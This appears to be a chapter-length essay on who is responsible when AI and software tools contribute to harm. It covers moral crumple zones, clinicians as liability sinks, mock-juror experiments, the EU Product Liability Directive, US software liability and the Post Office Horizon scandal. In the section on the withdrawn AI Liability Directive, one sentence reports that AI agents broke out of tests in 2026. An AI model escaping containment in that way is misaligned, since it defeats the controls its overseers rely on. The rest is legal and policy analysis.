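A tool can meet every regulatory requirement and still contribute to a patient's death. When people ask who was responsible, they may mean one of three things. *Causal responsibility* means that someone's action or omission helped to bring about the outcome. *Moral responsibility* means that the person deserves blame for it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) lists two usual conditions for blame, which are that the person contributed to the outcome and that they understood the situation well enough. *Legal responsibility* means that a court can punish the person or make them pay compensation. Its conditions vary between areas of law. For example, a war crimes conviction requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, according to *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025).

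The person who helps cause a harm may not be the one who deserves blame or has to pay compensation. In the earlier hospital example, a sick patient dropped off the doctor's list because a blood-pressure cuff was too small. The nurse who fitted the cuff helped to cause this, but deserves little blame if the ward had no larger cuffs. If the nurse was negligent, the hospital may have to pay compensation even though its managers did nothing wrong.

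### Accidents without a single root cause

Suppose a patient gets a wrong dose only if a reading is wrong, the tool fails to flag it and the doctor fails to notice. If this happens to 100 patients, correct readings would have prevented all 100 wrong doses, and so would a tool that flagged the errors or doctors who noticed them. Each of the three failures accounts for 100% of the harm, so there is no natural way to divide the harm into shares that add up to 100%.

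Dekker (2011), in *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0*, argues that accidents in complex systems emerge from relationships between parts, many of which looked normal at the time. The main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. A screw and nut that adjusted the tail had worn out for lack of grease. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing them every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours, and four further extensions raised it to about 2,550 by 1996. Each extension saved money immediately, but the loss of safety was hard to measure. The longer interval also meant that one missed greasing, which had mattered little when the next was 350 hours away, could be fatal.

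Dekker's account nevertheless includes people who had the power and the duty to act. The airline lacked adequate technical data showing that the longer intervals were safe. In 1999, a supervisor at the regulator warned that a shortage of inspectors was raising the risk of an accident at Alaska Airlines. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled interval. In *Rule-6 tames complexity*, Cooper (2024) objects more generally to the idea that people must accept accidents as unpreventable products of complexity.

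Dekker would reply that these failings are obvious only in hindsight, and that an investigator should ask why they seemed acceptable at the time. That is a good reason to assign blame carefully, but not to stop assigning it. Even when an accident has no single root cause, an organisation may have failed to justify a decision it was obliged to justify.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame for a system's failure despite having limited control over it. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology instead.

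One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Two weeks after the accident, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had shut off pumps they should have left running. But they had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected its own readings and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. Elish adds that regulators certify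 an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so once it has done that, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail.

People may blame the nearest person before anyone knows the facts. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was switched off. They also cited the driver's failure to brake in time.

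These cases show that moral crumple zones occur, but not how often. Elish chose them to illustrate the idea and studied press coverage and official reports rather than court judgments. The operators and pilots also made mistakes, so some blame was fair. In other cases, blame has gone mainly to organisations, as in the official report on the 2003 blackout and the UN mission's findings on Minab.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

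Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to English medical law in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from everyone else involved in an AI tool, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Under National Health Service guidance in England, a health professional must take the final decision. A doctor using a diabetes tool may not know that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups, but may still be liable for following it.

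An injured patient has good reasons to sue the doctor rather than the software's developer. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence than a claim that the software was defective, and the doctor's employer has to pay for the doctor's negligence, so the patient can expect to receive the money. The doctor could ask the developer for a contribution, but the developer's contract may rule this out. Since the hospital usually pays, being found at fault affects the doctor more than the cost does. That can still do serious harm, because clinicians involved in accidents sometimes suffer depression or post-traumatic stress.

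This prediction about how lawyers will behave is plausible, but Lawton and colleagues cite no court case in which it happened with an AI tool. They also had funding from the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing negligence claims. *Accidental injustice* (2024) similarly predicts that courts would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects. Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

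### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Experiments with mock jurors measure blame more directly. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical malpractice cases. They considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors who learned the AI's error rates were more lenient.

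The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist using an AI system missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent damage. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice. The margin of error on this 22-point difference is about 11 points. The second reading did not help the patient, but it made the radiologist look more careful. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

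Error rates matter in court because the cases that lead to lawsuits are not typical. In the earlier example of a tool used where 1% of cases have the condition, 11 out of 12 alerts were false. A radiologist who dismissed an alert after a careful look would usually be right, but only the patients with the condition would have a reason to sue. Jurors who don't know about the 11 false alerts could easily overestimate how strong the warning was. Radiologists who expect this may accept alerts they believe are false, which would lead to unnecessary tests.

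Other experiments compared AI advice that followed standard care with advice that departed from it. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an American study of 2,000 adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a doctor chose a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The 2026 study's German sample included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

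| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | The opposite | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | The same | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | The opposite | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people think it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, but see little difference between accepting and rejecting non-standard advice. However, a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives a non-standard dose, so that comparison can't separate the effect of rejecting the advice from the effect of the dose. The table groups the ratings by the dose the doctor gave. For the same dose, doctors who agreed with the AI got higher ratings in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.76 points, and four of these differences were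 statistically significant.

All the averages were above 4, the middle of the scale, so even going against both the AI and standard care did not seem clearly unreasonable to participants. The researchers dropped almost half of the American participants, who had not finished the survey or had failed attention checks. Ratings of a short scenario are weak evidence of what a jury would decide after days of testimony.

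The results suggest that doctors may take more blame for rejecting AI advice than for following it. They don't show whether clinicians become liability sinks, because participants judged only the doctor. A proper test would let participants divide the blame between the doctor, the hospital and the supplier, and would vary how much control the doctor had.

### When the person has less control

Liu and Li (2026) came closer to such a test in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*. They gave each of 300 adults one of three versions of a legal case in which the decision gave too little weight to mitigating facts. Participants then rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

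| The AI's part in the decision | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| It searched and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| It made a recommendation that the reviewer could revise | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| It did most of the analysis, and the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer's rating fell in the third version, so people don't always blame the nearest person. But participants knew from the story exactly how much control the reviewer had, which newspaper readers usually don't know in the first days after an accident. Moral crumple zones may therefore depend partly on missing information, which fits Elish's view that they tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident.

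The participants were all aged 18 to 35, and the versions differed in several ways at once, including the reviewer's authority and the chances to step in. Participants also could not blame the developer or the court that adopted the system. Instead, much of the blame went to the software, which cannot pay compensation or change the court's policies. The University of Zurich's *New Publication* warns that blaming AI in this way could make its owners, users and designers less accountable.

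Faas and colleagues studied how responsible the operators themselves feel. In their online experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A video of each flight stopped and showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the first nine emergencies, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash.

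Participants with a single available action felt significantly less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and had known less. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another in how responsible they felt. The developer's rated responsibility did not change significantly either, so the responsibility that the first group no longer felt did not move to the people who had built the system. (The paper's summary says the same of the AI's responsibility, but its results section reports a difference between the groups with one and six actions.)

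Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making operators feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The group with only one available action made fewer mistakes in the first nine emergencies, so its members may have felt less responsible partly because they had caused fewer crashes. In the last emergency, even people with six available actions could not save the drone, so their choice was not meaningful. The results may therefore show that people feel responsible when they appear to have a choice, even if that choice cannot change the outcome.

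The participants were not drone experts, and nobody could get hurt. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how much responsibility they deserve. Still, limiting the options improved accuracy only when one option remained, which left the person with almost nothing to decide.

An organisation could exploit this by giving operators a second button that makes no difference. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise the phrase "human in the loop" because it can make a system sound safe without evidence of what the person contributes. They add that some European data protection rights apply only to fully automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to include a person in name only.

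### Who should answer for the harm

One position is that whoever makes the decision should answer for it. An injured patient then knows whom to ask for an explanation, and the decision-maker has a strong reason to check the advice. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) points out that decision-makers also know about exceptions that designers cannot turn into rules. American aviation law, for example, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Holding decision-makers responsible is fair only if they have the time, information and authority to decide differently.

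A second position traces responsibility along a chain from design to deployment. Walker-Munro and Assaad, in *The guilty (silicon) mind* (2023), discuss who bears the legal risk when a person works with or oversees an AI. Assaad and Williams cite their work as a way to examine a system's whole life and find where it failed. In the case of the small cuff, such an examination might look like this:

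| Person | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | That the cuff did not fit | Measure again with a larger one |
| Model developers | That blood-pressure readings are sometimes wrong | Make the tool flag readings that conflict with other results |
| Display designers | That the list left out patients just below tenth place | Show how close the scores were |
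| Hospital managers | That doctors might rely on the list alone | Require regular checks of the other patients |
| Doctor | Only that the patient was not on the list | Very little without another source of information |

The table makes it much harder to blame only the doctor, but a chain can also let everyone blame someone else. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that when designers and decision-makers divide responsibility, neither takes charge of some cases because each assumes the other is handling them. Assaad and Williams recommend documenting the roles of the tool and its users. For the hospital, this would mean naming the person who has to look for patients missing from the list before anyone is harmed.

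According to the third position, some harms leave a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. Justice in Conflict describes such a gap for autonomous weapons. If a weapon unpredictably attacks civilians, its commander and programmers may have contributed to the attack without the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a conviction requires. With decision support, a person approves the attack, but they may also lack the required state of mind if they reasonably relied on false information.

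Assaad and Williams argue that a machine cannot take over responsibility, and that people who let a machine make a decision remain liable for that decision because they chose to give the machine that role. They say that if the false missile alarm of 1983 had led to an attack, the person who made the final decision would ultimately have been liable.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, is a good test of these claims. When a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not. The technician then repeated the treatment, and the patient received a massive overdose. Six such accidents are known. Elish writes that operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The technicians helped cause the overdoses, but at least until patients reported pain, they did not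 know enough to deserve blame. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the New York Times called the fault a "Computer Mistake" in a headline.

The claim that delegation does not absolve humans passes this test if it means that some human remains answerable, since people designed, tested and sold the machine. The claim about the final decision-maker does not hold as a general rule. A technician who repeats a dose because the screen says the first one failed has made the final decision, but on false information that they could not check. An officer who launched missiles after an alarm would be in the same position only if they had no way to verify the alarm and no good reason to doubt it, and Petrov did have reason to doubt his.

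In a harder case, the developers could not have known either. Suppose a tool passes 3,000 tests without a failure, which rules out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. If hospitals use it for 100,000 patients, it could still harm up to about 100 of them. No one could have predicted which patients, and perhaps no one was careless. But the developers and hospitals knew that the tests did not rule out such harm, and they went ahead anyway. They may not deserve blame for any single injury, but it can still be fair to expect them to help the injured patients. *Accidental injustice* suggests that lawmakers consider *risk pooling*, in which the parties share the cost of such injuries. A pool could compensate patients without first finding a doctor at fault. It would also need to charge more for tools that cause more harm, or suppliers would have less reason to improve them.

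## How liability law handles proof in complex cases

A patient who has no access to a compensation pool usually has to sue and prove the claim. How hard the claim is to prove depends on whom the patient sues, in which country, and what records exist. A hypothetical claim can illustrate this.

A hospital in the European Union buys a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs in January 2027. One company sells it, a second trained the model inside it, and a third runs the record system that feeds it data. In March the seller installs an update. Of every 500 patients with a clot, the old version flagged 400 and the new one flags 430, but the new one misses 15 that the old one caught. All 15 take beta-blockers, and the new version misses them because it gives more weight to a fast pulse, while these drugs slow the heart. One such patient arrives with chest pain. The tool shows "low risk", and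 the doctor accepts this and sends the patient home. Two days later the patient collapses and suffers permanent brain damage.

### Three defendants

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three legal routes to compensation. Under *fault liability*, the patient has to prove that someone caused the harm intentionally or carelessly. Under *strict liability*, a person who runs a dangerous activity has to pay if that danger causes harm, even if they took every care. Under *product liability*, a producer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the producer wasn't careless, but the patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

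| Defendant | What the patient has to prove | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (fault) | A competent doctor would have ordered a scan despite the low score, and the scan would have prevented the injury | Experts may disagree about how far a doctor should rely on the tool |
| Hospital (fault) | Its doctor was careless, or managers were, for instance by installing the update without checks, and this led to the injury | The patient doesn't know what the managers checked or how much time the doctor had |
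| Supplier (product) | The tool was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Outsiders can't inspect the model, the old version may be gone, and three companies can blame each other |

Courts usually judge a doctor against the accepted standard of care, with help from medical experts. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a clinic where this would be unfair. The clinic buys an accurate tool, reduces its doctors to checking the output, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. A doctor there may fall below the standard because the clinic designed the work that way. The patient then has a better claim against the clinic than against the doctor, but needs the clinic's staffing records to make it.

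### "But for" causation

The patient normally has to show, against every defendant, that the injury would not have happened but for the fault or defect. For the update, the patient has to show what would have happened if the old version had still been running. Suppose that the old version flagged 80% of similar patients, that doctors order a scan after 85% of alerts, and that prompt treatment prevents this injury in 70% of cases. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three happening is only 47.6% (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.7). American and English courts ask whether the claim is more likely than not to be true, so they would reject it if these figures were the only evidence.

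The result could reverse if an expert runs the old version of the tool on the patient's stored data and it raises an alert. The first step would then be certain, and the chance would rise to 59.5%. For this test, the patient would need the old version and the exact inputs the tool received that day, including any later corrected. Only the companies and the hospital may have these.

Some American states relax the rule by letting patients claim for a lost chance of recovery, so a patient who lost a 47.6% chance can receive 47.6% of the full compensation. The UK's highest court refused to allow such a claim in a 2005 cancer case.

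The test also fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the record system also sent the tool an old, slow pulse reading that would have suppressed the alert even without the update. The updated tool would have missed the clot even with a correct reading, so each company can say that its own fault made no difference. Under the test, neither fault is responsible for any of the harm, whereas each of the three failures needed for the wrong dose in the earlier example was responsible for all of it. Courts have developed exceptions for such cases, but these vary between countries, and the patient first has to discover that there were two faults.

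Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that proof can be difficult even if the defendant hands over its documents, training data and logs. An expert may be able to show that a learned model's output changed but not why. A system that keeps learning may no longer exist in the form that produced the advice. These problems are less of an obstacle when a tool has numbered versions, because the court only needs to know whether an update changed the patient's result, not why it did.

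### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. It also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. However, it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, which would count against any argument a supplier could make that a risk score is only information.

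A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. One missed clot doesn't prove that the tool is defective, since no one can expect it to find every clot. Showing that the old version was better isn't enough either, because the existence of a better product, even an earlier one, does not by itself make a product defective. A stronger argument is that the supplier made the tool less safe for a recognisable group and told nobody. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the effects of connected products and, for a product meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it. A warning in the manual that doctors should always check the result would not make an otherwise defective tool safe.

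The patient can ask the court to order the supplier to disclose evidence, after presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the supplier to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. Here the most useful evidence would be the old version, the inputs, and both versions' results for patients on beta-blockers.

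If the patient still lacks proof, the court may have to presume it.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The supplier did not disclose relevant evidence as required | The tool was defective |
| The tool broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm | The tool was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The tool was defective |
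| The tool was defective, and this kind of harm typically follows from such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The third row won't help in this case because it covers obvious malfunctions, such as an exploding bottle, and "low risk" looks like any other output. The last row is meant for cases like this one, and the directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under the preamble, the patient also need not explain how the AI system works or how its features make the proof harder.

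How much this helps depends on each country's ordinary standard of proof. The directive doesn't define "likely", but its preamble contrasts the word with the high degree of probability that national courts often require. In a country with that higher standard, a patient with a 59.5% chance would probably lose under the ordinary rule but could win with the presumption. The presumption may add little where courts already require only that a claim be more likely than not. A patient with a 47.6% chance could lose in either kind of country.

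The supplier can rebut every presumption. For example, it can show that the update made no difference by running the old version on this patient's data and also getting "low risk". Suppliers therefore have a reason to keep old versions and good records.

### Updates, retraining and shared blame

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The European Union has removed this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. The March update clearly falls under this exception. The supplier would have a better defence if the hospital had refused a later update that fixed the problem.

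Hospitals that retrain a tool on their own patients' data, as many do with Epic's sepsis model, may become liable as its manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A modification that the original manufacturer authorises remains within its control, so a hospital that follows the supplier's retraining procedure should be less exposed to this liability than one that makes its own changes.

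The supplier can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available then, regardless of what the supplier knew. In this case the defence looks weak, because a test on patients taking beta-blockers would have exposed the problem. States may restrict or drop the defence. Covington (2025), in an overview updated in August 2026, lists nine states that planned to keep it, some with exceptions, while Finland's draft left it out.

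The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the patient. If the company that sold the tool and the company that made its model are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, which protects the patient if one of them is bankrupt. The companies can then settle each one's share between themselves. A contract can't limit the patient's rights, but the directive does not appear to stop a supplier from making the hospital promise to reimburse it.

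National fault law still governs claims against the doctor and hospital, and the new presumptions do not apply to them. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so the Dutch families whom the tax office wrongly accused of fraud could not have used it to recover the money they lost.

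### From 9 December 2026

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old rules covered products from before that date. Neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

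Many hospitals will go on using tools they bought earlier, and the old rules continue to apply to these. But an update can bring a tool under the new rules, because the directive's preamble treats a substantially modified tool as entering the market on the day of the change. Where safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Lawyers may therefore argue for months about whether an update was substantial before they discuss what happened to the patient.

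The directive doesn't bind companies directly, so each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve others had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) pointed out that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

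National laws will also differ, although the directive was meant to prevent most differences. Finland and Sweden proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland has to adopt the new rules but the rest of the United Kingdom does not, so a patient in Belfast could have an easier claim than one in London against the same supplier.

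### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people who sue for fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that someone had breached a duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that it had. The rules would have covered losses that product liability leaves out, such as those from discrimination.

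The proposal would probably have done little for the patient with the clot, because it left out cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person made the decision. Wilson and colleagues note that this exclusion, like the data protection rules mentioned earlier, rewarded companies for including a person in name only. Citizens' groups also complained that the proposal protected trade secrets better than claimants, who would still have found it very hard to prove causation.

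The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to revive it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

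Kokalari's reply doesn't fully answer the argument, because safety rules are meant to prevent harm and liability rules to compensate for it. The patient receives nothing from a fine under the AI Act. The supporters' comparison with other manufacturers is out of date for physical injuries, since the new product rules already cover them. The gap is mainly in financial losses, discrimination and harm from systems not yet on the market. This last problem became more urgent after AI agents broke out of tests in 2026, and it comes up in an interview with the Italian member Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). A new proposal that copied the old exception for human decisions would still not cover most decision-support tools.

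### The same claim in the United States

American malpractice law varies by state, but the patient generally needs an expert to testify that the doctor fell below the professional standard. That standard can change as tools spread. A doctor may be careless to trust a tool when a patient's pulse is unreliable, and may eventually be careless not to use one at all.

The claim against the supplier faces several hurdles. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, which comes from drug and device cases, a manufacturer usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. Federal law also blocks many state claims over devices that went through the FDA's strictest approval process, though most AI devices go through a less strict one.

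To prove a design defect, the patient commonly has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect this to be very difficult for complex AI. It is easier after an update, because the old version is a working alternative. The supplier would answer that the old version was worse overall, since it found 400 clots and the new version found 430. The patient could then propose a better alternative, such as running the old version for patients on beta-blockers, or argue that the supplier should have warned the doctors.

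In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University searched more than 800 American software cases for guidance and found 51 that involved physical injuries. Few concerned AI, so they had to reason from cases about ordinary software. The cases fell into three groups: faulty software for managing care, doctors who followed software's advice, and software inside devices such as surgical robots. Written decisions are a skewed sample because most claims settle or never reach a court, so the count cannot show how often patients are harmed or compensated.

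*Lowe v. Cerner* is one of the clearer precedents. A patient suffered brain damage after surgery when an order for continuous oxygen monitoring, entered in the hospital's software, did not take effect as the doctor intended. In 2022 a federal appeals court allowed the claim over the software's design to continue, so the doctor's part in the error did not automatically protect the supplier.

In a more recent case, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The ruling helps the patient with the clot only a little, because a supplier could argue that a risk score is expression too.

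Contracts often determine who finally pays. A supplier may limit its liability or require the hospital to cover any claims against the supplier. Such a clause doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it, but it can leave the hospital paying for a defect it could not have found. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate these terms, and to be most careful with tools whose errors are likely, hard for staff to notice and seriously harmful. A large hospital group can negotiate more easily than a rural clinic.

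Two bills introduced in the Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defects. The RISE Act would protect developers from many claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their tool, provided they publish its design details and known limits and keep them up to date. In the case of the clot, the RISE Act would probably protect a supplier that had disclosed the problem with beta-blockers. The doctor would then carry more of the risk, which is reasonable only if the warning reaches the doctor in time and in a usable form.

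### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In contrast to the EU's presumption, English law presumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 1999, criminal prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had worked properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical.

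The Post Office scandal showed the danger of presuming that a computer works properly. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon that showed money missing from their branches. The defendants often suspected the software but could not see its error records, so they could not produce the evidence that would have rebutted the presumption. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

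The base-rate problem described earlier also affects computer evidence. In an invented example, Horizon creates a false shortfall in 5 of 10,000 branches in one month, and managers at 5 other branches steal. The software is right about 99.95% of branches, but the courts see only the shortfalls, and half of those are false. The computer scientists Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas argued in 2020 that the presumption does not fit large programs, which almost always contain errors.

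If the clot case arose in England, the hospital's log might show that the tool displayed an alert and the doctor ignored it. If the alert had in fact frozen, as FirstEnergy's alarms did, the doctor would need evidence of this from the hospital or supplier. Civil courts can order disclosure, so the doctor is better placed than the Post Office defendants were, but the doctor must first know what to ask for.

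In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the criminal rule that presumes computers work properly. Restoring the old rule would force prosecutors to prove that every phone and breath-testing device worked, even where nobody disputes it. A narrower reform would require the party relying on a complex system to disclose its known faults, recent updates and error logs, and would drop the presumption if that party refused. This is close to the European approach, and it would have helped the people accused on the basis of Horizon data.

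### Why military cases differ

The families of the children who died in Minab can't bring a claim like the patient's. International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a tool misled them, but normally another state pursues the claim. Immunity usually prevents Iranian courts from giving an enforceable judgment against the United States, and American law bars most claims over combat or injuries abroad. Contractors who followed government specifications also have a defence. The United States sometimes makes voluntary payments to families without admitting liability.

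*Command responsibility* is a form of criminal liability and does not compensate victims. It applies to commanders who failed to prevent or punish crimes that they knew, or had reason to know, their subordinates were committing. If the officers who approved a strike lacked the mental state required for a war crime, there may be no underlying crime for which a commander could be liable.

### What each reform would do

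Strict liability is the simplest reform for patients, because nobody has to show that the tool was defective. It also gives suppliers a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a tool injures 20 of its 100,000 patients a year, at an average loss of €300,000, and extra tests costing €1 million would prevent five of the injuries. The tests save €1.5 million in harm. But if only one injured patient in ten wins compensation, the supplier saves just €150,000 and has no financial reason to run them. The tests pay for themselves only when more than two-thirds of the injured receive compensation. (This ignores legal costs and reputation.)

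The difficulty with strict liability is deciding which injuries to count. The clot tool misses 70 of every 500 clots even after the update. If doctors working alone would miss 150, the tool prevents 80 misses, but a supplier that had to pay for every missed clot would still owe compensation for the other 70. A hospital without a tool would owe nothing for the 150 unless its doctors were careless. Having to pay for every miss could make a useful tool too expensive to sell. Strict liability fits better where the tool adds a new danger, such as the 15 clots that only the update missed, but it would still be necessary to prove which cases those were.

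Easier proof is a compromise that leaves suppliers free of liability for unavoidable misses but holds them liable when they withhold evidence or when a defect is likely. It may also reduce claims against doctors, since patients have less reason to sue them if suing the supplier becomes practical. The drawbacks are record-keeping, more lawsuits and some wrong results, because a likely cause is not always the real one. Large suppliers can handle these drawbacks more easily than small ones. The directive makes one concession to small software makers by allowing the company that builds their component into its product to agree not to seek repayment from them.

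Insurance ensures that a liable company can pay, though it does not determine who is liable. Insurers also reward safety if they charge less for well-tested tools. But they have little data on new tools, and one bad update can injure patients in a hundred hospitals in the same week. Simultaneous losses are much harder to insure than separate accidents, so premiums may be high or policies may exclude AI.

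A compensation fund can cover patients whom the other methods miss. New Zealand already pays for many injuries from medical treatment regardless of fault, and in return largely bars lawsuits over them. Patients receive help sooner and doctors avoid a trial, but the awards are limited and suppliers face less pressure to improve. The EU directive lets states set up funds, preferably without public money, for people who get nothing because no one is liable or the company is bankrupt. For AI tools, such a fund seems better as an addition to easier proof rules than as a replacement for them, because lawsuits also force companies to disclose what went wrong.

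There is no evidence yet of how the new European rules affect patients or suppliers. The Commission has to evaluate them by 9 December 2030, and its report must cover costs, benefits and whether manufacturers can still buy insurance.
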